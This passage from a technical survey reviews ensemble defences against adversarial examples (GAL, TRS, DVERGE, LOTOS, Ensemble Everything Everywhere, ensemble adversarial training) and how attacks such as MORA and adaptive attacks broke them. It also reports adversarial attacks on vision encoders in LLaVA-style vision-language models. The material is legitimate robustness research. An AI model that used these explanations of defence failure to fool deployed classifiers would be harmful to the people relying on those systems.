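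Gradient alignment loss (GAL), which Sanjay Kariyappa and Moinuddin Qureshi also proposed in 2019, works on the gradients. It adds a multiple of

log Σ exp( cos( ∇ₓLₐ, ∇ₓL_b ) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of members a and b. The exponential gives most weight to the pair with the most similar gradients. Low cosines should make it harder for one change to raise every member's loss, but GAL measures gradients only at the training points. An attack can move to a nearby point where the gradients are more alike.

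TRS, by Zhuolin Yang and others in 2021, addresses this problem. For each pair of members, it penalises

λ₁ · | cos( ∇ₓLₐ, ∇ₓL_b ) | + λ₂ · max over nearby x′ of ( ‖∇ₓLₐ(x′)‖₂ + ‖∇ₓL_b(x′)‖₂ )

The second part keeps the loss from becoming steep near the training points. This discourages members that look different at a training image but become fragile in the same way a short distance from it. It also resembles adversarial training, since each update requires a search for the worst nearby point.

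DVERGE, which Huanrui Yang and others introduced in 2020, makes members resist each other's non-robust features:

1. Take two training images, such as a cat and a dog.
2. Change the dog slightly until the internal activity of member j looks as if its input were the cat. A person still sees a dog.
3. Train every other member to label the changed image "dog".

DVERGE trains the other members, but not member j, to ignore the fragile pattern that member j uses for "cat". Each member can therefore keep a weakness as long as the others do not share it.

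### Orthogonal layers

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) developed *LOTOS*, the newest of these methods, in response to a side effect of making networks smoother. They limited how much each layer of a network could stretch its input, which also limits the network's Lipschitz constant. In ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks, tighter limits made each network more robust but increased the transfer rate between them. They define this rate as the share of successful attacks on one model that also fool another, counting only inputs that both models originally classified correctly.

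Smoother layers can make an ensemble more robust even if they raise the transfer rate between its networks. Suppose attacks fool the first network on 80% of inputs and half of the successful attacks transfer to the second, so 40% of inputs fool both. If smoother layers cut the first figure to 50% and raise the transfer rate to 70%, only 35% of inputs fool both. Smoothness therefore helps the ensemble less than the individual networks' gains suggest.

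Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem. If two models' losses have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, their average losses under the same attack of size ε differ by at most 2Lε more than without an attack. But a small L limits the damage to both models as well as the difference between them, so the theorem does not prove that mistakes transfer, and the measurements are better evidence.

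Their method, LOTOS, compares the same layer in two networks. If A and B are the two weight matrices, let vᵢ and vᵢ′ be the i-th most strongly stretched input directions of A and B. LOTOS adds a multiple of

Σ wᵢ · ( max(0, ‖Avᵢ′‖ − m) + max(0, ‖Bvᵢ‖ − m) )

to the average loss of the members. The sum runs over the top k directions, the weights wᵢ never increase with i, and m is the length that the method allows without a penalty. For example, suppose A leaves the first coordinate unchanged and shrinks the second to 0.2 of its size. With k = 1, w₁ = 1 and m = 0, the penalty is 2 if B does the same and 0.4 if B does the reverse. In the second case, a change that one layer passes on in full shrinks to a fifth in the other.

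The link between this penalty and an attack is clearest in the first layer, where both networks receive the same pixels. In later layers, the same coordinate may represent unrelated things in the two networks. Reordering one network's hidden units can change the penalty without changing that network's outputs, so the penalty measures only indirectly whether two networks fail on the same inputs.

LOTOS adds little computation to training. For an ensemble of N members, the extra computation is similar to that of adding N − 1 inputs to each member's training batch, and a small k is enough for convolutional layers. It also works when the members have different architectures. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report that it raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10 by 6 percentage points against black-box attacks, which cannot use the ensemble's gradients and so are a weaker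 test than direct attacks. They also report that adding LOTOS to earlier methods for training robust ensembles raised their robust accuracy by 10.7 points.

### Direct attacks on diverse ensembles

ADP was one of the thirteen defences Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020. The original tests used an ensemble of three small ResNets and iterative attacks with only ten steps of ε/10. Ten such steps are just enough to get from the original image to the edge of the perturbation set, so the attack has none left to correct a step in the wrong direction. Much of ADP's reported robustness disappeared under stronger attacks.

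The other methods had the same problem. In 2022, Yunrui Yu, Xitong Gao and Cheng-Zhong Xu introduced MORA, an attack designed for ensembles. It reduced most of the diversity-trained ensembles they tested to zero or near-zero robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02, smaller than the usual 8/255 (about 0.031). The result held whether the ensembles averaged scores, averaged probabilities or took a vote.

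Yu and colleagues give two reasons why earlier attacks overestimated these ensembles' robustness. Some members have gradients that are hard to follow, and the members' gradients may also cancel when the attack adds them up. If brightening a pixel fools one member and darkening it fools another, their gradients at that pixel can sum to zero. PGD then doesn't change the pixel, even though a change in either direction would help. MORA reweights the members during the attack, so it can concentrate on those whose errors would change the ensemble's answer. Methods that make the members' gradients different therefore also make a standard attack less reliable.

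Diversity training can still help by reducing transfer, which an attacker without access to the ensemble may have to rely on. But it mostly makes the members' weaknesses different without removing them, so an attacker with the weights can look for a single change to the input that exploits them together.

### "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that builds an ensemble from a single network. The network receives several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions, and the defence reads predictions from its intermediate layers as well as its last. It then adjusts the scores and takes the median across predictions for each class, so that one very confident prediction cannot decide the result.

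Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 without adversarial training, and about 78% and 51% with some. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10, between these two results. Attacks on the new defence produced image changes that looked to people like the target class, which many researchers regard as a sign of real robustness.

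Later in 2024, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini, Francesco Croce, Florian Tramèr and others showed that the defence was not robust. They traced its apparent success to severe gradient masking, caused by the random noise and the rule that combines the predictions. Standard adaptive attacks cut robust accuracy from 62% to below 15% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to below 15% on CIFAR-100, at the same ε of 8/255.

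The median, like the noise, could mislead AutoAttack. It passes on a gradient only from the middle prediction, or the middle two, so changes that would push other predictions towards the wrong class appear to have no effect until one of those predictions becomes the median. The recognisable attack patterns were not reliable evidence of robustness, since they also appeared in a model that attacks could still fool on most images.

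### Combining vision encoders

A newer test uses vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors that a language model takes as input. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) trained versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, with one or two encoders.

CLIP, the usual encoder, has no adversarial training. FARE is a version of CLIP with some adversarial training, which keeps its outputs close to the original ones. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G are large encoders adversarially trained on web-scale images and text. The table shows results for a white-box attack at ε = 8/255. The caption score compares the model's captions with human-written ones and can exceed 100. Accuracy is averaged over three sets of questions about images.

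| Encoders | Caption score without an attack | Caption score under attack | Question accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 8.4 | 17.1% |
| FARE | 117.9 | 46.7 | 28.0% |
| AdvXL-H | 108.4 | 72.7 | 28.8% |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 75.6 | 32.1% |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.9 | 10.9 | 15.9% |
| AdvXL-G and FARE | 116.8 | 49.3 | 27.8% |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 77.1 | 31.9% |

Adding CLIP to AdvXL-G removed nearly all of its robustness. Without an attack, the pair's caption score was almost the same as CLIP's, which suggests that the language model had learned to rely mainly on CLIP. This makes sense under ordinary training, because CLIP is the more informative encoder on unmodified images. The pair was also more accurate than AdvXL-G alone (87.2% compared with 83.2%) in a test of whether a model describes objects that are not in the picture. Testing only on unmodified images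 would therefore favor the pair, despite its lack of robustness.

Malik and colleagues conclude that the least robust encoder inherently limits the robustness of the combination. This fits the pairs with CLIP and FARE, but it is too strong as a general rule. AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H together had a caption score of 77.1 under attack, slightly above either encoder alone. On questions, the pair did better than AdvXL-H and about as well as AdvXL-G. Its differences from AdvXL-G are small, and some could be noise. A combination of two robust encoders can evidently match the better one but offers little more.

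The same study shows that transfer tests can make an ensemble look more robust than it is. It used a stronger attack that tries several reference captions and spends more effort on images that are harder to attack. At ε = 8/255, attacking AdvXL-G directly lowered its caption score to about 47, while images made to attack AdvXL-H lowered it only to 95. For AdvXL-H, the scores were 44 under direct attack and 93 with images made to attack AdvXL-G. A direct attack on the pair lowered its score to 48, almost the same as for AdvXL-G alone, even though the transfer results suggested that the two encoders had different weaknesses and should protect each other.

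Attacks transferred much better from FARE to CLIP than the other way, an asymmetry also seen between Goodfellow and colleagues' standard and adversarially trained networks. Attacks on CLIP barely affected FARE, while attacks on FARE lowered CLIP's caption score to 45. Attacks on the two AdvXL encoders did much less damage to CLIP, leaving its score above 110. So attacks on a robust model do not always transfer well to a fragile one, and those on FARE probably did partly because FARE was derived from CLIP.

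### Robust members and larger single models

The failures above mostly involve ensembles whose members are fragile on their own. Goodfellow and colleagues' twelve networks had standard training, as did the basic versions of ADP and GAL. Adversarial training helped much more than averaging did. One adversarially trained network had 17.9% error under FGSM, compared with 91.1% for the twelve-network ensemble. The comparison is inexact because the adversarially trained network was unusually large and FGSM probably overstated its robustness.

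Ensembles of adversarially trained networks hold up better because each member is somewhat robust on its own. But Dbouk and Shanbhag measured only small gains over a single adversarially trained network, and a larger single network can match a score-averaging ensemble that uses the same amount of computation.

Malik and colleagues also got better results from one good model than from two, and the kind of adversarial training mattered more than adding a second encoder. AdvXLCLIP-L alone had a caption score of 53 under the stronger attack at ε = 8/255, compared with 48 for AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G together. It is smaller than either of them and had adversarial training on images and text, but not their later stage of adversarial training on ImageNet. The language models were trained slightly differently in the two tests, but this probably explains little of the gap, since AdvXL-G's score differed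 by only about 2 points between the two set-ups.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Ensemble adversarial training has a misleading name, because it produces a single model. Florian Tramèr and others introduced it in 2017 because a network trained against FGSM can learn to hide its gradients instead of becoming robust. Attacks made on other models avoid this problem because the network cannot affect their gradients. The method works as follows:

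1. Train several models in the ordinary way and keep them fixed.
2. For each batch, make adversarial inputs with a single-step attack on one of these models or on the network in training.
3. Train the network to give the correct labels to both the original and the changed inputs.

At prediction time, only the last network runs, so there is no vote. This training greatly improved resistance to transferred black-box attacks on ImageNet, and one of the resulting models won the first round of a 2017 competition for defences. Later black-box attacks that transferred better reduced its accuracy considerably.

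A 2023 method by Chawin Sitawarin and others similarly trains a model against attacks on many publicly available models. This makes sense if attackers are likely to start from those models. The method protects less well against an attacker who has the trained network's weights, because the training attacks are made on fixed models and are not optimized to find that network's worst perturbations.
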